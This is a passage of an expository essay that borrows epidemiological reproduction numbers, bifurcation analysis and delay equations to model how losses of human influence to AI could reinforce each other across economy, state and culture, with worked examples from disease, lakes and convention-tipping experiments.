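The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population where everyone else is susceptible. A disease spreads if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. The primer *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) lists estimates of 1.5 for the spring wave of the 1918 influenza in Geneva and 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s. In a simple model with a perfect vaccine, spread stops once more than 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. That threshold is 33% for that influenza and 93% for measles.

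The average is harder to define when there are several types of case. In a mosquito-borne disease, people infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people. Suppose each human case leads to four mosquito cases on average, and each mosquito case to half a human case. Neither number alone gives the epidemic's growth rate per generation, because the two alternate. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, proposed following the infection over many generations and taking the average growth factor per generation. Here cases double every two generations, so R₀ is √2, or about 1.41.

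To calculate this in general, one writes down a *next-generation matrix*, a table whose entries give the number of new cases of each type that one case of each type causes. Van den Driessche and Watmough set out the procedure in 2002 for models made of differential equations. The first step is to separate the terms that create new cases from the terms that remove or move existing ones. In the chain model, the couplings create new losses. For example, each unit of loss in the economy creates losses in the state at a rate of 0.8/τ. The terms that pull each variable back remove losses, so a unit of loss lasts for τ on average. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives 0.8. Each entry is therefore just a coupling strength:

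$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns show where a loss occurs, and the rows show where it causes new losses, both in the order economy, state, culture. R₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. One mix of losses keeps its proportions from one generation to the next, and R₀ is the factor by which that mix grows or shrinks. For the original chain with its single loop, R₀ is 0.796.

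That is the cube root of the loop gain, 0.504. The reproduction number measures the change per step, and the loop gain measures the change over a full lap of three steps. Both have a threshold of 1 because the cube root of a number is below 1 exactly when the number itself is.

Research on mosquito-borne diseases also has two ways to count reproduction, per step or over the full cycle. According to *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics*, the convention is to use R₀², the number of people whom one infected person infects by way of mosquitoes. In the chain model, the loop reaches the threshold when all three couplings each rise by a factor of 1/R₀, or when one coupling alone rises by a factor of 1/g.

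### The number depends on what counts as a new case

Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, explain how the same model can have different, equally correct values of R₀. Their simplest example is a cell that completes its cycle with probability p and then divides. If both resulting cells count as newborn, R₀ is 2p. If one counts as the mother, which may divide again, R₀ is p/(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the same growing population has a reproduction number of 1.2 or 1.5. Both formulas give 1 at p = 0.5, and they show that R₀ falls on the same side of 1 under every permissible way of counting.

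In the model with two loops, one can count every loss as a new case, or count only losses in the economy and treat losses in the state and culture as stages a case passes through on its way back to the economy. One can also count only losses in culture.

| What counts as a new case | s = 0.5 | s = 0.62 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 0.96 | 1 | 1.09 |
| A loss in the economy | 0.90 | 1 | 1.22 |
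| A loss in culture | 0.84 | 1 | 1.80 |

With s = 0.9, someone could quote 1.80 to alarm people or 1.09 to calm them. Unless the researchers also stated what they had counted, readers could learn little from a published reproduction number for disempowerment beyond whether it was above or below 1.

Counting only losses in culture makes sense on one condition, that the short loop between economy and state has a gain below 1. The same condition applies to a disease that Cushing and Diekmann consider, in which health officials count only people with symptoms. This works as long as people without symptoms can't keep the infection going among themselves. If they can, the epidemic grows even when no symptomatic person infects anyone, and the reproduction number based on symptomatic cases is useless.

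A higher reproduction number doesn't necessarily mean faster growth either. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, point out that infections with a high R₀ do not necessarily spread fast, because a generation can be long. In the chain model, the growth rate is (R₀ − 1)/τ if every loss counts as a new case, but this formula fails if the three sectors have different relaxation times.

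### Which coupling to cut

With s = 0.9, the short loop has a gain of 0.72 and the sum is 1.224. The system runs away, and a disturbance doubles about every 8τ. If a government could weaken just one coupling, the different ways of counting would be useful because each can help assess a particular intervention.

Epidemiologists faced this problem with measures that reach only some hosts, such as vaccinating cattle but not the wildlife that reinfects them. They use a *type reproduction number* for measures aimed at one type of host. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, generalised it to measures aimed at one kind of contact between types. Their *target reproduction number*, T, is the average number of new infections through the targeted contact that each such infection causes, directly or through a chain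 of other contacts. If T is above 1, cutting the targeted contact by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/T is enough to stop the spread.

Every loop in the model runs through the coupling from economy to state, so T for that coupling is the full sum, 1.224. To bring the sum below 1, the coupling would have to fall by more than 1 − 1/1.224, or 18.3%, from 0.8 to below 0.654. A cut of exactly 18% would leave the sum at 1.004, just above the threshold.

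The coupling from state to culture needs a much larger cut. A loss that passes through it reaches the economy and then the state. It can return to culture at once, or it can first go round the short loop once, twice or any number of times:

$$T = 0.504\,(1 + 0.72 + 0.72^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.504}{1 - 0.72} = 1.80$$

The required cut is 44.4%. In this model, T always equals the gain of the loops that use the coupling divided by 1 minus the gain of the loops that avoid it. The table shows the results for every coupling and includes a second case in which the state affects the economy more strongly.

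| Coupling to weaken | Cut needed at s = 0.9 | Cut needed at s = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | 18.3% | 35.2% |
| State to economy | 31.1% | 52.3% |
| State to culture | 44.4% | no cut is enough |
| Culture to economy | 44.4% | no cut is enough |
| All four equally | 8.1% | 17.2% |

At s = 1.3, the short loop has a gain of 1.04 and runs away even without culture's influence, so a perfectly independent press and school system would not stop it. The formula for T no longer works there, and Shuai and colleagues leave the number undefined because no amount of effort on the targeted contact could succeed. If the copying loop within culture is also added, at a strength of 1.1, no cut to any single coupling is enough, because removing either runaway loop leaves the other one running.

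Anthrax in animals has the same structure as the model with two loops, with animal, carcass and spores in place of economy, state and culture. An infected animal dies and leaves a carcass. Other animals catch the disease by feeding on the carcass, or from spores that form there and spread into the surroundings. With the baseline values in van den Driessche's primer, the loop through carcasses alone has a gain of 1.137 and the loop through spores has a gain of 0.114, for a total of 1.251. Because both loops run through carcasses, removing slightly more than 20% of infected carcasses at death would bring the total below 1. Destroying every spore would only reduce it to 1.137.

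A small difference in one loop's reproduction number can determine whether a large cut to another loop would be enough. For a cholera outbreak in Angola in 2006, the primer gives a reproduction number of 4.84 for infection through contaminated water and 1.05 for infection directly from person to person. On those figures, clean water alone could not have ended the outbreak. If the second number had been 0.95, clean water could have ended it, but only by reaching 99% of people. In either case, an official would probably decide to work on hygiene as well.

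Bringing the sum down to 1 is also a modest goal, because amplification is still enormous just below the threshold. Limiting amplification to 5 requires a sum of no more than 0.8. At s = 0.9, that means cutting either the coupling from economy to state by 35% or the coupling from state to culture by 84%. Cutting the coupling from state to culture can't bring amplification down to 3, because the short loop alone amplifies the pressure by a factor of 3.6. Measures that look roughly comparable as ways to avoid runaway can therefore differ greatly in how much influence people keep.

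These percentages don't measure how hard each cut would be to make. An 18% cut to one coupling may be far harder to achieve than a 44% cut to another, especially if the first means changing how a state funds itself and the second means a new press law. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* compared epidemic measures for groups of different sizes by multiplying 1 − 1/T by each group's share of the population, which gave the share of all people whom each measure had to reach. Couplings between sectors have no such common unit. A shared coupling like economy to state is a good place to start looking, but it isn't necessarily the best one to weaken.

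### What would count as infection and recovery

Unlike a count of measles cases, a measure of lost influence depends on the scale the modeller chose. The choice doesn't matter here, because R₀, like the loop gain, is the same on every scale.

Measurement is a harder problem, as researchers found with tuberculosis in British cattle and badgers. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* explains that a reproduction number estimated for one species while ignoring the other is really a type reproduction number, because it includes infections that passed through the other species and back. Published estimates run from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and from 1.025 to 1.35 for badgers. If both type numbers are finite and above 1 in the same area, neither species can sustain the disease alone, and each depends on reinfection from the other. However, the badger estimates grew with the length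 of observation, which would fit a disease that sustains itself in cattle and keeps spilling over into badgers.

Economists would have the same problem if they measured how losses of influence in the economy lead to further losses there. In the model with s = 0.9, a long study would give a number near 1.22, even though the economy has no direct effect on itself. Regulating how firms treat one another would then achieve nothing, because the feedback runs through the state. A short study might miss the slower route through culture and give a lower number.

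The analogy with disease fails for resistance. A case of measles can't cause a negative number of new cases, and the method doesn't allow negative entries in the matrix, so it can't include the balancing arrow for protest and protective rules. If the rules respond promptly, they can be treated as faster recovery instead. With resistance of b = 0.5, a loss in the economy lasts only 1/1.5 as long, and the sum falls from 1.224 to 0.816. Rules that arrive late need their own equation, and a reproduction number can't represent them.

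An epidemic also starts from a natural zero, a population without the disease. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026) describes a political model with a similar threshold, in which corruption and the relationships that sustain it reinforce each other until they overcome the forces that wear corruption down. The paper calls its corruption-free state an idealised reference and does not claim that any real political system is like it. The same caution applies to a reference society in which people have lost no influence. If people have already lost a good deal of influence, the couplings that matter are those at the present level of loss, which may differ from those at the reference level.

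In simple models, epidemics also burn out, because people who recover are immune and the disease eventually runs short of people to infect. Nobody has shown that people who regain influence become immune to losing it again. In both fields, a reproduction number below 1 guarantees only that small outbreaks fade, since some diseases can persist below 1 if they start from enough cases.

Recovery is probably the weakest part of the comparison. An influenza patient is infectious for about five days, and doctors can check this. For lost influence, recovery means everything that the pull-back terms stand for, such as strikes, elections, court cases and new firms that still want human staff. Nobody has measured how long that takes, and the threshold depends on it. Suppose AI makes strikes ineffective, so that people regain economic influence at half the previous rate, while the state and culture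 go on pushing the economy as hard as before. A loss in the economy then lasts twice as long and does twice as much damage. In the original chain with one loop, the gain rises from 0.504 to 1.008, and the system runs away even though no sector pushes any harder on another. (A sector that takes on losses more slowly as well as recovering more slowly would leave the threshold where it was.)

Faster recovery can therefore also replace a cut to a coupling, and the target reproduction numbers give how much faster it must be. At s = 0.9, the loop stops running away if people regain influence over the economy more than 1.224 times as fast as before. To achieve the same through culture, recovery there would have to be more than 1.8 times as fast.

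## Drawing a bifurcation diagram

A *bifurcation diagram* plots all the equilibria of a model against one of its parameters and marks which are stable. It shows the pressure at which an equilibrium disappears and the state in which society would settle afterwards. The loop gain and the reproduction number can't show either, because they only describe how a small loss behaves near one equilibrium. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of equilibria (or of repeating cycles) as the parameter passes a critical value, called its threshold.

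### From an equation to a curve

The work begins with finding the equilibria. In the saturating model, the rate of change is zero when

$$a = x - \frac{k\,x^2}{1+x^2}$$

Finding the loss x from the pressure a means solving a cubic equation, which can have three solutions. It takes only arithmetic to choose a loss and calculate the pressure that would hold society there. With k = 1.8, a loss of 0.20 requires a pressure of 0.131, and a loss of 0.35 requires 0.154. A loss of 0.50 requires only 0.140, because at that level the loop produces more of the loss by itself. The required pressure falls to 0.094 at a loss of 0.89 and then rises again. On a graph with pressure along the bottom and loss up the side, the points form an S.

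The next step is to test the stability of each equilibrium. A small disturbance grows or shrinks at the rate g − 1 per relaxation time, where

$$g = \frac{2kx}{(1+x^2)^2}$$

is the loop gain at that equilibrium. The lower and upper stretches of the S have gains below 1 and are stable. The middle stretch has gains above 1 and is unstable. A model with several variables has several such rates, and one growing pattern is enough to make an equilibrium unstable. (If the growing pattern is an oscillation, the change is a Hopf bifurcation, which delays can cause.)

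The shortcut of calculating the pressure from the loss doesn't work for most models, so a computer has to follow the curve step by step, which is called *numerical continuation*. Suppose the program has found that at k = 1.8 and a = 0.10 the lower equilibrium is x = 0.130. The gain there is 0.45, so each extra unit of pressure adds about 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.8, units of loss. For a = 0.12 the program predicts x = 0.166. It then corrects this estimate with Newton's method, a standard way of improving an approximate solution, and gets 0.171. It repeats both steps for the next value of a.

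This simple version fails at the end of the lower stretch, because there is no nearby equilibrium at the next higher pressure. Programs such as AUTO and MatCont instead take steps of a fixed length along the curve and solve for a and x together, so they can follow the curve round the bend and along the unstable stretch. Simulations alone are unlikely to reveal that stretch, because every simulated path moves away from it. It matters because it marks how large a push society can withstand.

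Each bend in the S is a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and disappear. The required pressure stops rising or falling there, so its slope with respect to x, which is 1 − g, is zero. The loop gain g is therefore exactly 1 at every fold. For example, at k = 1.8 and x = 0.35, the formula gives g = 1.26/1.26 = 1.

### Where the saturating model tips

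At k = 1.8, suppose the outside pressure rises very slowly from zero. The loss rises smoothly at first, to 0.17 at a pressure of 0.12 and 0.29 at 0.15. When the pressure reaches 0.154, the lower equilibrium disappears, and the loss climbs from 0.35 to 1.25 with no further rise in pressure. If the pressure then falls back to 0.15, the loss drops only to 1.24. Society stays near the upper equilibrium until the pressure falls below 0.094, when the loss drops from 0.89 to 0.12. This difference between the outward and return paths is called *hysteresis*.

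The size of this effect depends on the reinforcement strength k:

| k | Tips at a = | Loss before and after tipping | Recovers at a = |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.54 | no tipping | changes smoothly | – |
| 1.6 | 0.181 | 0.46 to 0.87 | 0.174 |
| 1.8 | 0.154 | 0.35 to 1.25 | 0.094 |
| 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.30 to 1.54 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.105 | 0.22 to 2.16 | −0.275 |

As k rises, society tips at a lower pressure, and the pressure must fall further before society recovers. Above k = 2, the recovery threshold is negative, so the loss persists even when the pressure is removed. At k = 2.5, the counter-pressure needed for recovery is more than two and a half times the pressure that caused the loss.

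The value 1.54 comes from the steepest point of the reinforcement curve x²/(1 + x²), at x = 1/√3, or 0.58, where the slope is 3√3/8, or 0.65. The loop gain can therefore reach 1 only if k is at least 8/(3√3), which is 1.54. At that value of k, the two folds merge at a pressure of 0.192, at a point called a *cusp*.

A smooth response can still be steep. At k = 1.5, the gain reaches 0.97, and a rise in pressure from 0.19 to 0.21 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.75. At k = 1.6, society tips, but it recovers if pressure falls to just 0.007 below the level at which it tipped. People living through these two cases would have trouble telling them apart, although only the second has a threshold in the strict sense. The cusp also appears in models built from individual behaviour. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* models people who act once enough of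 those around them do. The final share of people acting changes smoothly on one side of the cusp and can jump on the other.

Tipping can be slow even when the jump on the diagram is large. With k = 1.8 and a pressure of 0.16, about 4% above the threshold, a loss that starts at zero takes about 43 relaxation times to reach 1. It spends much of that time near 0.35, where the rate of change is almost zero. The loss stays below 0.42 for roughly the first 26 relaxation times, and during that period returning the pressure to 0.15 would still bring society back to the lower state. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about coral reefs, where quick action could rescue a system that has in effect already tipped. But officials could also pass the threshold, see nothing dramatic for decades and wrongly conclude that it did not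 exist.

### What a test near zero misses

In the earlier example with k = 2.5 and no outside pressure, small disturbances die out, but any push beyond x = 0.5 leads to a lasting loss of 2. The loop gain is 0 at the healthy equilibrium (x = 0), 1.6 at x = 0.5 and 0.4 at x = 2. Because the gain is 0 at the healthy equilibrium, a researcher who gave the society a small nudge there would see it recover in one relaxation time, as if the loop didn't exist.

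As the pressure rises, the gain at the lower equilibrium rises too, but the margin for surviving a sudden push shrinks well before the gain looks alarming:

| Pressure a | Resting loss | Loop gain there | Loss beyond which society tips | Sudden push needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

At a pressure of 0.05, less than half the tipping threshold, society has already lost 30% of its margin, though the loop still looks weak, with a gain of 0.29. An auditor who wants to know whether society could survive a large disturbance therefore needs to know where the unstable equilibrium is. Small experiments can't locate it because they never take society near it. Hastings and colleagues call it *shock-induced tipping* when a single large disturbance carries a system past this boundary while its parameters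 stay the same.

### Thresholds without a jump

A loop gain of 1 doesn't always lead to a jump. In the simplest epidemic model, people recover without becoming immune, and time is measured in average infectious periods. If i is the infected share of the population and R the basic reproduction number, then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = R\,i\,(1-i) - i$$

The infected share i has one equilibrium at i = 0, whatever the value of R, and another at i = 1 − 1/R. Below R = 1, i = 0 is stable and the second equilibrium is negative, which is impossible for a disease. The two equilibria meet at R = 1 and exchange stability, so above R = 1 the second is stable and i = 0 is unstable. This is a *transcritical bifurcation*. Both equilibria continue to exist on either side of it, unlike at a fold, and the stable infected share rises continuously from zero. It is about 5% at R = 1.05 and a third at R = 1.5. If R falls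 again, the infected share declines along the same path, so there is no hysteresis.

Policymakers would need to prepare very differently for a threshold of this kind, because crossing it slightly causes a small lasting loss that they can undo by reversing the change that led to it. A measured gain that approaches 1 doesn't show which kind of threshold lies ahead. That depends on how the gain changes as the loss grows. In the epidemic, the gain falls as the disease runs out of people to infect, whereas in the saturating model it at first rises with the loss.

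An exact transcritical bifurcation also requires that zero remains an equilibrium. If infections arrive from outside at a constant rate of 1% of the population per infectious period, the crossing becomes a smooth curve. The infected share is then about 6% at R = 0.9, 10% at R = 1 and 15% at R = 1.1, with no sharp threshold. In a model of disempowerment, the outside pressure a has the same effect. A fold is more robust, since a small change to the model moves it without removing it.

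Epidemic models can also have a sudden threshold at R = 1. Suppose infections become easier to pass on as they become more common, perhaps because clinics run out of room to isolate patients. An invented version of the equation is

$$\frac{di}{dt} = R\,i\,(1-i)(1+3i) - i$$

When i is close to zero, the added factor is close to 1, so the reproduction number is still R and the healthy state still loses stability at R = 1. But once R passes 1, the disease jumps to two thirds of the population. Lowering R to 0.9 still leaves 61% of people infected. The disease disappears only when R falls below 0.75, where the infected equilibrium ends in a fold.

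This is a *backward bifurcation*. The new branch of equilibria starts at R = 1 and runs back towards lower values of R before it turns. Between 0.75 and 1, a small outbreak dies out but a large one persists, and at R = 0.9 the dividing line is 6% of the population. Something similar could happen with AI if every organisation that stops training junior staff makes experienced people harder for others to find, so that dependence on AI becomes harder to avoid as it spreads.

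### The same equation in lakes

The saturating model is based on an ecological model of shallow lakes, which Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) introduced in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. Eutrophication happens when a lake receives too many nutrients, often phosphorus from fertiliser. Algae multiply and cloud the water, and plants on the lake bed die for lack of light. The creatures that shelter among the plants and eat the algae disappear too, and sediment that used to store phosphorus starts to release it. In their research survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, Gromov and Upmann (2021) note that a 1978 model of outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a forest insect, already had very similar features.

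In Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), whose paper is *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, the equation takes the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \ell - b\,x + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

where x is the amount of phosphorus, ℓ is the inflow from farms and towns, and b measures how fast the lake loses phosphorus compared with how fast the sediment can return it. (The paper writes a for the inflow.) Dividing by b and changing the unit of time gives the saturating model, with k = 1/b and a = ℓ/b. The paper's three cases match the ones above. A lake with b above 0.65 responds smoothly, one with b between 0.5 and 0.65 can tip and recover, and one with b of 0.5 or less can't recover even if the inflow stops. For b = 0.6, the lake turns cloudy at an inflow of 0.102 and clears at about 0.090. In the saturating model, this corresponds to k = 1.67, with thresholds of 0.170 and 0.150.

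Mäler and colleagues point out that a lake trapped in the cloudy state can still recover if b changes, for example because managers release a certain type of fish. The equivalent for society would be to weaken the reinforcement. Lowering k from 2.5 to just under 2 would let the loss return to zero once the outside pressure ends. If a pressure of 0.10 continued, k would have to fall below about 1.79. The diagram shows which combinations of lower pressure and weaker reinforcement would be enough for recovery.

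Lakes also show how much the numbers depend on the shape of the curve. Gromov and Upmann explain that researchers usually set the exponent in the last term to 2 for convenience, and say that larger values wouldn't change the qualitative picture much. That is true, but raising the exponent from 2 to 8 steepens the curve and lowers the value of k at which tipping becomes possible from 1.54 to 0.49. A lake with k = 1 therefore can't tip when the exponent is 2. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) uses an exponent of 8 in an example equivalent to k = 1, and finds a clear state at 0.54 and a cloudy one at 1.49, with an unstable equilibrium between them at 0.97.

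Ecologists can check the shape against measurements of lakes, and Mäler and colleagues describe the model as well tested, though estimates of its parameters vary considerably from lake to lake. There are no such measurements for lost influence, so although the thresholds in the table of k values follow from the equation, there is no evidence that the equation describes society.

### A social threshold predicted and then tested

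Researchers have predicted at least one social threshold and then tested it in an experiment. The threshold is how large a committed minority has to be to overturn a convention that everyone else follows. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, cite earlier theories and case studies with estimates ranging from 10% to 40% of the population.

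The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name. Then confederates of the researchers, posing as ordinary players, all began to use a different name and never gave it up.

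Five groups had a minority of less than 25%, and all of these minorities failed, including one of 21%. On average, only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name at the end. The five minorities of 25% or more all succeeded. Those of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the other players, and one of 31% won over everyone. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded.

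The prediction came from a model in which each player uses whichever name they met most often in their last M interactions (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials*). Data from earlier experiments on the same website suggested M = 12. With that value, the model correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices, and simulations of large populations tipped at a minority of about 24.2%.

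This threshold is a fold, and the same shortcut used for the saturating model can find it. Let C be the committed share of the population and q the share of all choices that favour the new name. Let F(q) be the chance that the new name has a majority among 12 remembered choices, with ties decided at random. Committed players always use the new name and the others use it with probability F(q), so at equilibrium

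$$q = C + (1-C)\,F(q), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad C = \frac{q-F(q)}{1-F(q)}$$

A committed minority of 19% keeps the new name at 20% of choices, and a minority of 22.3% keeps it at 25%. The required minority peaks at 24.2% when q = 0.32, then falls to 20.4% at q = 0.40. If the minority is larger than the peak value, there is no equilibrium in which most people keep the old name. The loop gain is (1 − C) times the slope of F, and it equals 1 at the peak. The calculation agrees with the simulations, although it ignores chance.

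The experiment supports this prediction but doesn't establish the exact threshold. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the results fit any threshold in that range. Groups of this size also tip partly by chance, and the trials lasted only about 45 rounds on average. Under these conditions, the model itself gives no sharp threshold, only a range somewhere between 20% and 30%. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found in simulations that small populations tip below the threshold for large ones, and that short trials can end before a large enough minority has won.

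The threshold also depends on the players' memory and preferences. In the supplement's simulations, it is a little over 10% for people who remember only four interactions and about 40% for people who remember 100. If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, the threshold falls below 10%. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal value. They could predict the threshold because they had already measured how people behaved in that particular game.

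Later research on people broadly supports threshold models, though not always this one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports experiments in which people's preferences drifted gradually away from an existing norm. In 96% of the experimental societies, the paper's threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When the participants themselves chose the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports an experiment with 148 people in small groups, and argues that models without inertia and trend-seeking describe individual choices unrealistically. A model can therefore put the threshold in about the right place while getting people's reasoning wrong, but it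 may then fail when conditions change.

Resistance can remove the threshold. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* studies a model in which both sides have committed supporters. If committed supporters of the existing opinion fall below a critical share, a large enough rival group can tip the whole network. Above that share, the rival group gains ground only gradually as it grows. In such a model, a large enough group of people who refused to delegate decisions to AI would prevent a sudden change in norms, but not necessarily a slow one.

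Groups of interacting AI systems also have tipping thresholds, which can be very different from human ones. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of language models. In groups of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one committed agent out of 48 (2%) could overturn the weaker of two conventions. In groups of the older Llama 2 70B, overturning the stronger convention could require 67% of agents to be committed. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. The conventions were letters of the alphabet, and individual agents showed no significant preference between them before interacting, so testing one agent's first move would not have revealed which convention was fragile.

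These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, the experiment is a reason not to apply a threshold measured among people to a society where AI agents help form norms. Even for people, evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Eker and colleagues point out that few field trials have tested the role of a critical mass, and that real social systems have no single control variable like the number of confederates in a naming game.

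## Adding delays: regulation that responds late

A delay doesn't move any of the equilibria on a bifurcation diagram, because at an equilibrium old figures are the same as today's. It can still make a stable equilibrium unstable. Suppose people have lost some influence x, and regulators correct the loss in proportion to its size but act on figures that are T years old:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-T)$$

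Here k is the rate of correction, not the reinforcement strength of the saturating model. With k = 0.25 a year, regulators who see a loss of 0.4 reduce it by 0.1 a year. If their figures were up to date, the loss would fade smoothly at any value of k.

If regulators' figures are four years old, they do nothing for the first four years after a sudden loss of 0.4. They then reduce the loss by 0.1 a year, and it reaches zero in year 8. But their figures still show a loss, so they keep acting until year 12, when x is −0.2. In practice, an overshoot like this might mean that regulators keep tightening rules after the problem has gone.

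### How strong a late correction can be

To find when the loss can fade without overshooting, look for a solution that shrinks at a constant rate z/T. Substituting it into the equation gives

$$kT = z\,e^{-z}$$

The right-hand side peaks at 1/e, about 0.37, when z = 1. If kT is above this value, no such solution exists and the loss must overshoot. At kT = 1/e, the loss shrinks by 63% every T years in the long run. This value of k gives the fastest lasting recovery, because stronger corrections cause swings that slow it.

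At the upper limit, the swings stop shrinking. The curve x = cos(ωt) solves the equation only if ωT = π/2 and ω = k. This gives kT = π/2, or about 1.57, and one full swing takes 4T. Regulators then respond a quarter of a cycle late, so they push hardest just as the loss reaches zero. This change, in which an equilibrium loses stability to an oscillation, is called a *Hopf bifurcation*.

With a delay of four years, the limits are:

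| Correction rate k (per year) | kT | What happens after a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.09 | up to 0.37 | fades without overshooting |
| 0.25 | 1 | overshoots by half, then each swing is about half the last |
| 0.39 | 1.57 | swings for ever, with a period of 16 years |
| 0.50 | 2 | swings nearly double in size every 15 years |

### When the problem grows by itself

Now let the loss also grow at a rate r if nobody corrects it:

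$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x - k\,x(t-T)$$

The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed r. To see whether that is enough, suppose x changes slowly. The old figure is then roughly the present one minus T times the rate of change, and the equation becomes

$$(1-kT)\,\frac{dx}{dt} \approx (r-k)\,x$$

When k is just above r, the right-hand side is negative, so x falls only if the bracket on the left is positive, which requires rT < 1.

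A much stronger correction doesn't help either. The strongest correction that avoids growing swings satisfies k cos ωT = r and k sin ωT = ω. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\tan \omega T}{\omega T} = \frac{1}{rT}$$

The tangent of an angle between 0° and 90° is larger than the angle itself (in radians), so the left-hand side is above 1. If rT is 1 or more, the equation has no solution in that range, and the system is unstable for every value of k. The problem's doubling time is 0.69/r, so a response proportional to the problem's size can stabilise it only if the doubling time is longer than 0.69T.

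For a delay of four years, this means 2.8 years. Regulators also have less room for error as the problem speeds up:

| Doubling time of the problem | Growth rate r (per year) | Correction rates that stabilise it |
|---|---|---|
| no growth | 0 | up to 0.39 |
| 6.9 years | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| 3.5 years | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| 2.8 years or less | 0.25 or more | none |

A response that comes too late to stabilise the problem can still slow it, at best lowering its growth rate from r to r − 1/T, where T is the delay. If the problem doubles every two years and the delay is four years, a well-chosen correction lengthens the doubling time to about seven years. The limit on stabilisation depends only on the product rT, so slowing the problem's growth would help as much as shortening the delay.

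The same calculation works for the chain model with protest added, where rules reduce the economic loss by b units for every unit that remains. With a loop gain of 1.2 and b = 0.5, rules stabilise the system even if they arrive up to about nine relaxation times (9τ) late, because without rules losses would take 11τ to double. With a gain of 3, losses would double every 1.6τ, and no value of b can stabilise the system if the rules are more than 3.5τ late.

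### Responding to the trend

Suppose regulators also respond to how fast the loss is growing, by adding a correction of d times its rate of change, again using figures T years old. The bracket in the slow-change equation becomes 1 + d − kT, so the condition loosens to rT < 1 + d.

However, d has to stay below 1, because otherwise every sudden change leads T years later to a correction at least as abrupt, which regulators then correct in turn. Responding to the trend therefore at most doubles the limit, to rT < 2. The doubling time must still exceed 0.35T, or 1.4 years for a delay of four years. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) reports a similar factor of two for first-order systems that are unstable by themselves, but in the phase margin, which measures how far a response's timing can slip as a fraction of a cycle. Responding to the accumulated past loss did not improve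 that margin.

The extra room is hard to use because d has to be between 0.5 and 1 at rT = 1.5, and trends in social data are harder to measure than levels. Regulators could in principle go beyond both limits by forecasting the present from old figures and taking account of the rules they have already passed. At rT = 2, that forecast multiplies the old figure by 7.4. If the problem is growing 20% faster than they think, the right multiple is 11, and their estimate is a third too low.

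### Which lag the model needs

The European Union's AI Act shows how much the choice of T depends on what one counts. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that an amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

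| Step | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|
| Entry into force | 3.3 |
| First prohibitions apply | 3.8 |
| High-risk duties, original date | 5.3 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties, new date | 6.6 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products, new date | 7.3 |

None of these is exactly T, which in the model runs from a change in the loss to the resulting change in the correction. The proposal date is too late a starting point, because the Commission had to notice a problem and draft a law first. The application date is also an imprecise end point. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a rule in EU law is "applicable" when a regulator can enforce it, but in practice enforcement also had to wait for member states to set up their authorities. Some companies, however, change their behaviour before they have to.

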